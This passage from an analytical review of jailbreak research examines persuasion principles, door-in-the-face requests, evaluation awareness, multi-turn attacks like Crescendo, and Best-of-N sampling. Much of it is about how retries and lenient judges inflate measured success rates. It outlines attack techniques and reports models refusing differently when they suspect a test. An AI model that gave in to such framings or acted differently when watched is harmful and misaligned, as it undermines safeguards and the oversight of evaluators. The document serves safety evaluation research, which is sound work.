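| Principle | Insult, control | Insult, persuasion | Lidocaine, control | Lidocaine, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Commitment | 18.8% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Liking | 28.3% | 49.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
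| Reciprocity | 12.2% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% | 85.1% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Social proof | 90.4% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Unity | 2.1% | 46.5% | 29.6% | 54.2% |

On average, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. But the control rates for lidocaine range from 0.7% for the plain question to 99.9% for the liking control, although all seven controls ask for the same information. The liking control praised human beings, asked for a favour and introduced the request as a chemistry question. That change of wording made about as much difference as the most effective persuasion principle. It also left almost no room for praise of the model to raise compliance further, so the null result for liking is weak evidence that such praise has no effect.

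The average control rate of 33.3% therefore depends on which seven controls the researchers wrote, and is not a natural baseline for GPT-4o mini. Each comparison also tests a particular pair of prompts as much as it tests a principle.

The effect was smaller on other requests and on a larger model. With three more insults and two more medicines, persuasion raised compliance by an average of 28.4 points. Commitment was again the most reliable principle, but the order of the others changed. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, the researchers tested 49 combinations of request and principle. The model always complied with the control in 12 combinations and never complied with either version in 10. In the remaining 27, compliance rose from 23% to 33%. If the other 22 are counted as unchanged, the average rise across all 49 is about six points.

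### Regulated drugs and newer models

In a follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reasoned before answering. They asked the models how to make six regulated substances, including an anabolic steroid, an opioid and a stimulant. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and version, for a total of 126,000.

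Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. These figures count partial help as compliance, such as naming the ingredients but leaving out quantities or temperatures. The table gives the averages for each principle, rounded to whole numbers.

| Principle | Control | Persuasion | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
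| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. Commitment accounted for about a third of the total increase, and the other six principles raised compliance by an average of 12 points.

The control for commitment was again the plain question, which the models helped with 47% of the time, more often than with the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity or unity. The unity prompts described a scene in which the model was a chemistry student and someone asked it the question. The models helped 23% of the time when that person was a stranger and 45% when she was the student's sister, which is about the same as for the plain question. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from the stranger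 making the request look suspicious. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, reports a large change on one model: Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with the steroid request rose from 6% to 66%.

The comparison with the plain question might not hold for every model. Jordan reports plain-question compliance rates of 32.7% on GPT-5 mini and 26.2% on Gemini 3 Flash, which implies about 82% on Claude Haiku 4.5. On the first two models, some persuasive scenes may well have worked better than the plain question. Haiku's high starting rate also explains why commitment raised its compliance by only 15.9 points, compared with 33.1 on GPT-5 mini and 59.9 on Gemini 3 Flash.

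Obvious persuasion can backfire on newer models. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) quotes two of the researchers as saying that compliance plummets when these models detect a tactic, so the team had to make some cues less noticeable. If the researchers replaced prompts that backfired, the 21 rises show that some wording of each principle works, but not that an ordinary attempt at flattery or pressure would.

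### Why mild requests may not predict dangerous ones

The insult in the first study harmed nobody. The user had asked for it, and some prompts said it would cause no offence, so a model could reasonably comply. The lidocaine request involved an ordinary medicine. A cue that gets a model to comply with requests like these might have no effect when the model has strong reasons to refuse.

The wide range of control rates suggests that GPT-4o mini had no stable policy on either request. The second study used more serious requests, but Meincke and colleagues deliberately chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with. This made effects easier to detect, but the average rise of 16 points therefore applies to requests near the boundary of what the models would answer.

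A rise in compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% roughly doubles the odds, from 0.55 to 1.05. If the same cue doubled the odds on a request that a model answered 1% of the time, compliance would rise only to about 2%. But the odds might not change by the same factor. In the first study, authority raised compliance with the lidocaine request from 4.7% to 95.2%, a much larger increase in the odds.

Requests near the boundary also seem to be a minority. When Jordan resubmitted refused prompts that weren't openly harmful, only 1.9–15.0% of them, depending on the model, got both refusals and answers. The most permissive count raised these shares to 22–35%.

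Models also differ in which requests they refuse. Jordan found that GPT-5 mini reliably refused five of the six drug requests from the second study, while the newer GPT-5.6 sol reliably refused only one. A persuasion experiment with the same requests on GPT-5.6 sol would have few refusals to overcome, so it would provide little evidence about how the model handles requests it does refuse.

### Refusing a large request first

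People are more likely to grant a modest request after refusing a large one, which psychologists call the door-in-the-face effect. In the original experiment, which Cialdini and colleagues published in 1975, making the large request first raised agreement from 16.7% to 50.0%, although later reviews found a much smaller average effect. Jordan tested whether nine language models show the same effect.

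The main experiment used 60 questions that asked for a negative opinion about real institutions, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. The larger version of each question asked the model to rank every such institution, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Language models wrote 400 candidate questions. Jordan kept the 116 that Claude Opus 5 refused at least once in four attempts, then removed near-duplicates to reach 60.

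Each model received each small request ten times on its own and ten times after the larger version. Two judge models from other companies rated every reply, and a reply counted as compliance only if both rated it that way.

| Model | Asked directly | After the large request | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | +36.5 | 28.2 to 45.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% | +25.8 | 17.2 to 35.0 |
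| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% | +16.7 | 8.2 to 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% | +13.7 | 4.8 to 22.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% | +5.2 | −1.8 to 12.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% | −2.2 | −6.0 to 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 43.3% | −15.5 | −22.7 to −8.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% | −16.0 | −25.3 to −6.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 | −31.5 to −15.2 |

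The technique helped on four Claude models, backfired on a fifth and on the larger models from OpenAI and Google, and had no clear effect on the other two. Choosing questions that Opus 5 sometimes refused doesn't explain the difference between models. Jordan measured the direct rate again in new conversations, and the technique had the opposite effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose direct rate was similar to Opus 5's.

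In 42.5% of conversations, however, Opus 5 gave at least part of the ranking or didn't clearly refuse the large request, and it then granted the small request at least 97% of the time. After a clear refusal, it granted the small request 42.3% of the time. When Jordan compared only the conversations with a clear refusal to direct requests for the same items, the rise was still 27 to 34 points, depending on how the items were weighted.

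Two further conditions help explain the effect. In one, the model first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic, which lowered compliance on all nine models, by an average of 17.8 points. Using these conversations as the baseline instead of the direct request would have changed Jordan's conclusion for five of the nine models. The persuasion studies have the same problem, since their controls also contain text that can affect the answer.

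In the other condition, the model first refused a large request on a different topic. On every model, compliance with the small request was higher after the related refusal than after the unrelated one, by 0.7 to 22.8 points, and the difference was significant on seven models. Retreating from a larger version of the same request therefore seems to increase compliance in itself. But a prior refusal by itself lowered compliance on five models and raised it on two, Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, which is largely why the overall results differ in direction.

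The benefit didn't extend to ordinary refusals. Jordan repeated the test on six models, using prompts from public test sets that each model sometimes refused. None improved significantly, and Opus 5 fell by an estimated 13.3 points (interval −33.3 to +6.7). Most of these prompts asked for something usable, such as instructions or a message to send, whereas the main experiment asked only for an opinion. Neither test included openly harmful prompts, so the results provide no evidence that the technique works as a jailbreak.

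The search for suitable questions also suggested that models predict their own refusals poorly. When Jordan asked Opus 5 to write questions that it would refuse, only nine of the 40 (22.5%) passed the screening. GPT-5.6 sol, which had examples of what Opus 5 had refused and answered, succeeded with 28 of 40 (70.0%). The study was not designed to make this comparison, and the examples gave GPT-5.6 sol an advantage. When it had only a written description of the questions, 10% of its attempts passed, a lower rate than Opus 5's. When it had examples but had to cover assigned subjects and accusations, 22.8% passed, about the same rate as Opus 5's.

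### What models write about being tested

Models that reason before answering sometimes write that the user may be testing them, which researchers call verbalised evaluation awareness. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, distinguished between a model's belief that the user is testing its capabilities, such as its ability to follow complicated instructions, and its belief that the user is testing its safety, such as whether it will refuse.

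Qwen3-32B responded 500 times to each of 55 harmful prompts from FORTRESS, chosen because they had led it to mention testing most often. Another model classified its reasoning and judged whether each final response was a refusal.

| What the reasoning mentioned | Responses | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| A test of capabilities | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| A test of safety | 3,008 | 79.8% |
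| Both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| A test of an unspecified kind | 1,103 | 77.2% |

Among responses that mentioned a test, compliance was more common when the model believed the test measured capabilities than when it believed the test measured safety. The difference persisted when comparing responses to the same prompts, with compliance rates of 57.3% and 25.2%, a gap of 32.1 points (interval 20.4 to 42.0). But Qwen complied most often when it mentioned no test, so the results don't show that believing it is in a capabilities test makes a model more willing to help than if it hadn't considered a test at all.

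This part of the evidence is correlational. A model may be more likely to describe the prompt as a test of its writing if it has already begun to plan its answer, and as a test of its limits if it is already leaning towards refusal.

To test for a causal effect, Zhuang and Aranguri took 52 responses whose reasoning didn't mention a test, replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a remark about being tested, and had the model continue from each 50 times. When the remark didn't specify the kind of test, the model refused 58.7% of the time. The five remarks about capability tests led to refusal rates of 48.8–61.6%, and the six about safety tests led to rates of 60.4–70.7%. Ten of these 11 remarks changed the refusal rate in the expected direction (lower for capabilities, higher for safety), although three of those changes were not statistically significant. A similar pattern appeared in OLMo-3-32B-Think.

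The largest difference, 21.9 points, was between a remark about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse. The second may encourage refusal by mentioning it. A cleaner comparison, between two remarks that differed only in whether the test was "for capabilities" or "for safety", found a difference of 5.8 points (interval 2.5 to 9.5). The content of the belief therefore seems to have some causal effect, but one much smaller than the original 32-point gap.

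Every inserted remark also produced a higher refusal rate than the 42.3% among the 52 original responses. The experiment had no neutral remark on another subject, so the interruption itself might have contributed to the increase.

When the researchers instead cut off the reasoning just before a remark about testing, Qwen wrote another such remark 66% of the time, usually within a few sentences. These remarks may therefore often reflect how the model has already interpreted the prompt.

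Evidence from inside another model, QwQ-32B, supports this caution. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified neurons whose activity changed when the model wrote about being tested. On questions where the model never mentioned a test, holding 30,000 of these neurons at their usual level lowered refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while doing the same to random neurons lowered them only to 54.5%. The researchers estimated that the loss of remarks about testing accounted for 4–10% of the overall fall in refusals, and possibly none of it. About half of the fall came from the neurons' direct effect on a refusal direction. A link between talk of testing and refusal can therefore arise because the same parts of the model contribute to both.

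Other models may behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed because written remarks about testing had little causal effect in experiments on several open-weight models but increased refusals in a study of Kimi K2.5. Suspicion of a test could also reduce refusals. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes models that comply more readily with harmful prompts when there seem to be no real consequences.

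All of these experiments concern what the model itself thinks or writes. They don't show what happens when a user claims that a harmful request is only a test.

### Human-like influence or a different-looking request

Meincke and colleagues call the models' behaviour "parahuman", meaning that models act as if they had human motives even though they lack human experience. They suggest two causes. First, models learn from human writing, which contains many examples of people deferring to experts, returning favours and keeping commitments. Second, human raters then reward polite and cooperative answers. On this view, language models in general are susceptible to social influence.

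A simpler explanation is that the cues change what the request appears to be. A question from a famous chemist looks more like legitimate science than the same question from a stranger. A request for an insult looks like part of a game when it follows a milder insult. A model can use such information to judge a request without having anything like a wish to please or be consistent.

The simpler explanation fits several of the results. In the second study, liking and reciprocity, which reveal little about the purpose of a request, had the smallest effects, while commitment, unity and social proof changed the apparent situation more and had larger effects. Authority fits less well, because it should make a request look more legitimate but raised compliance by only 10 points. The GLM-4.7 results also don't support the simpler explanation, since removing the appeals to legitimacy made no detectable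 difference, while removing the promise of a gain did. But the researchers warn against ranking the principles by these results, because different wording could change the order.

Commitment may work because models often continue patterns in their input, which would not require a motive to be consistent. When a model has just explained how to make one compound, the conversation contains an example of the kind of answer the user wants next. Attacks that escalate gradually use the same tendency.

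The door-in-the-face results count against any claim that human influence techniques work on models in general. The technique is one of the best known, yet it helped on some models and had the opposite effect on others trained on broadly similar human writing. In people, it also works better when the request serves a good cause. When Jordan changed only who would benefit from 88 requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8% of the prosocial versions and 76.5% of the self-serving ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This tested refusal in general, not the door-in-the-face effect, but it showed no sign of the human preference for good causes.

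Jordan's explanation is that models try to stay consistent with the reasons they gave for refusing. Most refusals of the 60 questions said that an answer would be a guess. A model can then give a single opinion without contradicting itself, but it can't supply a smaller amount of something it has just called harmful. This would explain why the technique failed on requests for usable material. The behavior resembles human consistency, but it could also come from a model continuing the text of its previous answer.

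The backlash against obvious persuasion fits both accounts, since people resist when they notice manipulation, and manipulation is also a reason to suspect the person asking. The backlash can't explain the reversals in Jordan's study, because none of the 5,400 replies that followed a large request mentioned a persuasion tactic.

In Dolan's interview, the researchers said that models were more likely to do something if told that a survey of people supported it, but not if told that a survey of AIs did. This result might favour the human-like account, but a survey of people is also better evidence that an action is socially acceptable.

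To separate the explanations, researchers would need to measure how the model understands the request as well as whether it complies. They could ask a model who is probably making the request, for what purpose and with what risk, both with and without each cue. If flattery raised compliance without changing those answers, that would be evidence against the simpler explanation. The roleplay experiments suggest that this could happen, because the model's hidden states still differed strongly between harmful and harmless requests even when the framing prevented a refusal.

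## How search effort and grading shape measured success

A jailbreak method can have a high success rate because it gets many tries or a lenient judge, even if its wording is no better than that of other methods. When Zhang and colleagues gave five multi-turn methods the same limits and judges, success rates fell by up to 70.5 percentage points and the methods' ranking changed.

### Five methods under the same limits

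Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench, a framework that runs five multi-turn jailbreak methods under the same conditions. Crescendo starts with harmless messages and moves gradually towards the goal, basing each message on the model's last reply. X-Teaming also generates its messages during the conversation, but follows plans prepared in advance. Chain of Attack, Foot-In-The-Door and ActorBreaker generate their messages before the conversation starts, but can revise messages that fail.

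The researchers tested the methods on four models, using 159 HarmBench behaviours. They first used the settings from each method's original paper, with up to 50 exchanges. They then limited every method to ten exchanges and three retries per message, with no restarts after failure.

On GPT-5, the tighter limits cut Chain of Attack's success rate from 81.1% to 45.9%, while Crescendo's barely changed, from 24.1% to 24.8%. The methods that lost most rely on a long search, such as Chain of Attack, which backtracks repeatedly, and X-Teaming, which restarts with a new plan. On GPT-4o, Crescendo did better under the tighter limits (79.3% compared with 74.2%), but with 159 behaviours that difference could easily be due to chance.

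The limits changed several things at once, so the falls in success can't be attributed to the number of exchanges alone. The tighter limits show which method achieves most in ten exchanges, but the original settings are more relevant to an attacker who can use 50.

### How the judges change the ranking

The methods also differ in how they decide whether an attack has succeeded. Chain of Attack and Foot-In-The-Door have separate yes-or-no judges, while the other three methods in this experiment share a judge that scores harm from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues regraded the results and counted an attack as successful only if all three judges agreed. On GPT-4o with the original budgets, Foot-In-The-Door's success rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6%, while X-Teaming's fell from 87.9% to 72.6%.

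Success rates were almost certain to fall somewhat, because an attempt counted as a success only if all three judges agreed. The five-point judge was the strictest of the three, so rates for methods that already used it could be expected to fall less. But Foot-In-The-Door's own judge also seems to have been unusually lenient toward it. Chain of Attack's judge gave Foot-In-The-Door less than half the success rate that its own judge did, although the two judges' rates were similar for most other methods. The researchers suggest that a judge designed for one attack may be too closely fitted to it.

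Regrading with a stricter judge could be unfair to a method that used a lenient one. If the method stops as soon as the lenient judge counts an answer as a success, it never uses its remaining tries to get an answer that would satisfy the stricter judge.

The table shows the success rates on GPT-5 under each combination of budget and judge.

| Method | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Original budget, all judges | Limited budget, all judges |
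|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo rises from last place to second, and Foot-In-The-Door drops from second place to last. The gap between the best and worst methods shrinks from 57.0 points to 17.6. On the other three models, Crescendo comes first under the strictest conditions.

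Even the new ranking is uncertain. X-Teaming succeeded on about 11 more behaviours than Crescendo against GPT-5, and the standard formula for two proportions gives a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −2 to 16 percentage points, which includes zero.

### How much depends on the messages

Zhang and colleagues kept the budget and judges fixed, started with Crescendo, and replaced one component at a time with its equivalent from another method. Replacing the component that writes the messages lowered the success rate substantially. Replacing the components that revise failed messages and decide when to retry had a more moderate effect. They concluded that the message-writing component accounts for most of the remaining variation.

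The wording therefore still matters under controlled conditions, but the experiment can't show which features matter. The component that writes the messages determines their framing, tone, order and concreteness together, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the last message from that of the earlier ones. Crescendo and X-Teaming may do well because they respond to what the model has just said, but they differ from the other methods in other ways too. Every replacement also started from Crescendo or an improved version of it, so the results might differ with another starting point.

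In a related test, the researchers compared repeated runs of one general strategy with runs that each used a new strategy. The single strategy succeeded sooner, but the two approaches eventually reached similar success rates. When an attack tries many personas, much of its success could therefore come from the extra runs rather than the personas.

### The chance of at least one success

A short calculation shows how much extra tries can matter. Suppose each try succeeds independently with probability p.

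1. The chance that one try fails is 1 − p.
2. The chance that all N tries fail is (1 − p)^N.
3. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 3%, ten tries give 1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26.3%, and 50 tries give 1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = 78.2%. A researcher who tried a flattering request 50 times and a plain one ten times could find a gap of 52 points even if flattery had no effect. (A "try" here means a fresh attempt. Ten messages in one conversation are not ten independent tries, because each reply depends on the earlier messages.)

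Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. One attack succeeded on 89% of requests with 392 responses to each, while the other succeeded on 31% with one response to each. If each of 392 independent responses has only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 98%.

Repeating a plain request can work almost as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, using a setting that made its word choice very random. They got at least one successful response to 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. Some of the 160 requests were harmless, which probably raised both figures.

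### Why the tries are not independent

Many attacks use the model's last reply to write the next message, so one try affects the next. The formula also fails across a set of requests when some are harder than others, even if the tries at each request are independent.

Suppose each try succeeds 6% of the time on half the requests and never on the other half. The average is still 3%, but after 50 tries per request only 47.7% of requests have succeeded, compared with 78.2% if every request had a 3% chance per try, because more tries don't help with the second half. A failed first try also makes it more likely that the request is one that never succeeds, so the results of different tries are correlated.

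An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues fits this pattern. On the Vicuna model, a science-fiction framing succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request. With five responses per request, it succeeded on 66%, less than the 85.5% expected if every request had been equally difficult.

The same experiment shows how the number of responses allowed can change a conclusion about framing. It compared the science-fiction framing with a method that repeatedly rewrites the request. With one response for the fiction and up to 25 for the rewriting, the rewriting had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. When both had at most five, the fiction's rate was higher, 66% to 16%. The second comparison also cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

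### Success from random changes

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) showed that an attack can succeed without any persuasive framing. They made small random changes to the characters in a request and sent the altered versions until one worked. With up to 10,000 versions per request, they succeeded on 89% of requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude. These models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

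The researchers looked for patterns in the successful versions. They gave models lists of successful and unsuccessful text versions, and the models identified no difference between them. For spoken requests, they randomly changed features such as speed and pitch and found no significant relationship between the changes and the content of the request.

The successes were also hard to repeat. When Hughes and colleagues sent the successful text prompts again with the same settings, the models gave harmful answers only about 30% of the time on average. Someone who saw one successful prompt might credit its success to whatever unusual feature it contained, even though the same prompt would usually fail. A fairer test would send the prompt many times with and without that feature.

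With 500 tries on GPT-4o, the altered requests succeeded about 22 times as often as the unaltered ones, so repetition alone doesn't explain the results. The changes seem to have helped by making the model's responses more varied, not because particular changes suited particular requests.

Some requests were consistently harder than others. When requests were ranked by the number of tries they needed, the rankings usually correlated at 0.6–0.8 between models. Using the same data, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the formula worked well for each request separately, but the average success rate approached 100% much more slowly because a small number of requests were very hard.

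Which method works better can depend on the number of tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared random text changes with a model trained to write text to add to the request. On GPT-4.1-mini, the random changes did worse on the first try but were ahead by the fifteenth. By 1,000 tries, they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained model.

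Small experiments can also badly underestimate the effect of many tries. When Feng and colleagues measured each request's success rate over 100 tries and put it into the formula, their predictions for 1,000 tries were off by 12 points on average. A request with no successes in 100 tries gets a p of zero, but its real chance might be 0.5% per try, which would make success almost certain over 1,000. Estimating how difficulty varied across all the requests reduced the average error to 1.7 points.

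### How retries multiply a judge's mistakes

The retry formula also applies to a judge's errors. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful. If a model gives 100 harmless answers to a request and the errors are independent, the judge has a 63.4% chance of marking at least one as a success.

This makes success rates after many tries hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B. With one response per request, all three of their judges gave a success rate of 0%. With 100 responses per request, keyword matching gave 100%, a fine-tuned classifier gave 80%, and a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions gave 50%. One researcher read the answers and, in an informal and subjective check, put the rate at about 42%. Repeating the requests probably did produce some real harmful help, but the 100% figure is misleading.

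*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automatic judges against 6,642 human labels on several attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correcting for false positives and the lowest afterwards. Hughes and colleagues had reviewed every apparent success by hand, so this criticism applies mainly to later experiments that rely on automatic judges.

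The correction is fairly crude because it multiplies the success rate by the share of positive verdicts that were right. If a judge marks several answers to the same request as harmful, the chance that at least one really is harmful can be much higher than that share.

These results seem to conflict with those of Souly and colleagues, who compared their StrongREJECT grader with people on 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores differed from the human scores by 0.077 on average, compared with 0.580 for keyword matching. The average difference rose to 0.196 for responses that people considered at least partly harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only responses that a version of the StrongREJECT grader had already marked as harmful, which left out most obvious refusals. A judge can therefore be accurate overall but unreliable on the doubtful answers that matter most after many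 attempts.

Requiring several judges to agree doesn't fully solve the problem. For some behaviours in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were almost unanimous but still disagreed with the human labels. The three-judge results in MT-JailBench are stricter than the original ones but not necessarily correct.

Judges can also create false differences between models or methods, as Chouldechova and colleagues show with this formula:

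measured success rate = (share of harmful answers detected × true success rate) + (share of harmless answers wrongly marked × (1 − true success rate))

Suppose two models both give harmful answers half the time. On the first, the judge detects 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly marks 16% of the harmless ones as harmful, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, the shares are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, yet the second appears less safe. A framing that changes the style of the answers could produce the same kind of error.

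### When the grade rewards detail

Even an accurate grade can lead to the wrong conclusion about why a request succeeded. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) explains that StrongREJECT's specificity rating measures how detailed the harmful information in an answer is, and its convincingness rating measures how persuasive and well reasoned the answer is. Because both ratings apply to the answer, they don't measure how specific or convincing the request was.

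Suppose a model refuses a vague request and a concrete one equally often, half the time. When it answers the vague request, it gets 2 out of 5 for specificity and 3 for convincingness. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is (0.25 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.375. When it answers the concrete request, it gets 5 and 3, for a score of (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Counting refusals as 0, the average scores are 0.19 and 0.38.

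The concrete request appears twice as effective, although the model was no more likely to answer it. A cut-off can exaggerate the difference further. If only scores above 0.5 count as successes, as in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the success rates are 0% for the vague request and 50% for the concrete one.

The higher score is reasonable because a detailed answer would usually help an attacker more, but the score can't show that concrete wording overcame a refusal.

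A jailbreak can also make a model more willing to answer but make its answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model with its safety training removed. Dolphin answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, so differences in its scores should mainly reflect the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that made other models most willing to answer tended to lower both Dolphin's scores and GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

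The same approach could separate the two effects of a concrete request. Researchers could send vague and concrete versions of a request to a model that refuses neither, to measure how much the wording changes the grade through detail alone. They could then compare how often a model with safety training refuses each version.

Chen and colleagues counted only complete answers in their ablation, so it is more vulnerable to this problem than Chowdhury and colleagues' roleplay results, which include separate refusal rates.

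## How much of the earlier conversation matters

A multi-turn jailbreak may succeed because earlier messages make the model more willing to help, or because each new message gives the attacker another try. When researchers replayed successful conversations without their opening messages, they needed, on average, about half of the attacker's messages to get the same result. Chance may have made that figure too low, though, and in some controlled tests a single earlier exchange had a very large effect.

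### The case for gradual build-up

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) make the best-known argument for gradual build-up in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, which introduced the Crescendo attack. They argue that a model tends to follow patterns and gives the most weight to recent text, especially text it wrote itself. In their account, each small step towards the goal adds related material to the conversation, until the accumulated material, rather than any single message, overrides the model's safety training.

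They tested the idea on Llama 2 70B with a three-message conversation. The first message asked for a short history of English profanity, the second for the history of one swear word, and the third for a paragraph using it. They measured how likely the model's answer was to begin with "Sure" or with "I", because its refusals usually began with phrases like "I cannot".

| Messages sent | Estimated compliance with the last message |
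|---|---|
| Second | 36.2% |
| First and second | 99.99% |
| Second and third | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| All three, but the last one refers to the swear word directly | Under 1% |

Skipping the first message cut compliance with the same third message from 99.9% to 17.3%. This is direct evidence that an earlier exchange can change what a model accepts, but it comes from one mild task on one old model and measures only the first word of the answer. The last row shows that the final wording also matters a lot. The conversation let the user write "it" instead of referring to the word directly. When the user referred to the word directly, the model almost always refused, even with the full history.

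Tests with human attackers seemed to support the same view. In the 2024 paper *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues asked experienced testers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. The testers succeeded on 51.7–87.9% of 240 HarmBench behaviours, depending on the defence, and 91.62% of their successes took more than one turn. Six automated single-turn methods, tried on three of the defences, had a combined success rate of 8.3–68.3%.

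The most recent large comparison is *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 10,389 scripted multi-turn attacks with two to six messages each. The attacks' advantage over single-turn prompts grew with the number of turns, reaching 44.8 percentage points for six-turn attacks in one category of harm.

### Whether single messages had an equal chance

None of these comparisons put as much effort into single-message attacks as into multi-turn ones. In the study by Li, Han and colleagues, up to three people could spend as long as 30 minutes each on a behaviour, and their results were compared with those of automated methods. The researchers warn against a one-to-one comparison and suggest limiting human testers to a single turn in future work. Without that test, the 91.62% figure is hard to interpret, because a tester whose first message failed could continue in the same chat,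 and any later success would count as multi-turn whether or not the failed message had helped. Direct requests were also among the tactics that worked against all four defences.

*AutoAdv* (2025) has a similar problem. It reports a success rate of 86% for five-turn attacks and 35% for single-turn attacks, and suggests that long conversations weaken a model's defences. But five independent tries with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 1 − 0.65⁵ = 88.4% of the time. Real retries would succeed less often, so the conversation may have contributed something. Still, as Zhang and colleagues warn, a higher success rate may only reflect a larger search.

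*MultiBreak* selected its multi-turn and single-turn prompts differently. Song and colleagues kept a multi-turn attack if it succeeded in at least 75% of the combinations of target model and judge. They rewrote attacks that gave inconsistent results and kept the new versions that passed. The single-turn prompts came from a different generator, and the researchers describe no such filter for them. The 44.8-point gap also comes from the five categories where single-turn prompts did worst, so some improvement would be likely by chance.

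In a smaller test from the same study, researchers sent 50 new requests both unchanged, as single messages, and as newly generated conversations of two to six turns. The conversations raised the success rate from 14.0% to 16.8% on a DeepSeek model, from 8.0% to 14.8% on Qwen3-8B and from 8.0% to 20.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's rate on the main collection was 63–68%, depending on the judge, so much of that collection's strength probably comes from selecting attacks that work. Conversations of seven to ten turns did slightly better than the shorter ones on the first two models but worse on Llama, at 14.8%. Even this test was uneven, because nobody had tried to improve the single messages.

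*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by giving single-turn methods roughly as many calls to the target model as multi-turn methods. Across three models and three test sets, the single-turn method AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 40.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.6% for ActorAttack and 28.7% for Crescendo, both multi-turn methods. On HarmBench requests to gpt-oss-20b, however, ActorAttack succeeded 40.9% of the time and AutoDAN-Turbo only 3.8%.

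So multi-turn attacks have no general advantage over single-turn ones, but they can work much better on particular models. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with automated searches. Multi-turn search had a higher success rate only for some combinations of task and model, but it always found some failures in later turns that single-turn search had missed.

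### Replaying a conversation without its opening

In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (October 2026), Wei, Lee and Erichson tested how many of the attacker's messages were still needed in conversations that had already succeeded. They deleted messages from the beginning and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation, where the target model wrote new answers. This method avoided the comparison with single-turn attacks.

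They call the number of messages needed the effective horizon. Suppose a judge gave the answer at turn j a score of v. Replaying only the last k messages up to that turn gives a new score, v(k). The effective horizon is then:

H = the smallest k for which v(k) ≥ v − ε

Here ε is the largest allowed drop in score. The effective-horizon ratio is H divided by j. A ratio of 1 means the replay needed every message, and lower values mean it needed fewer.

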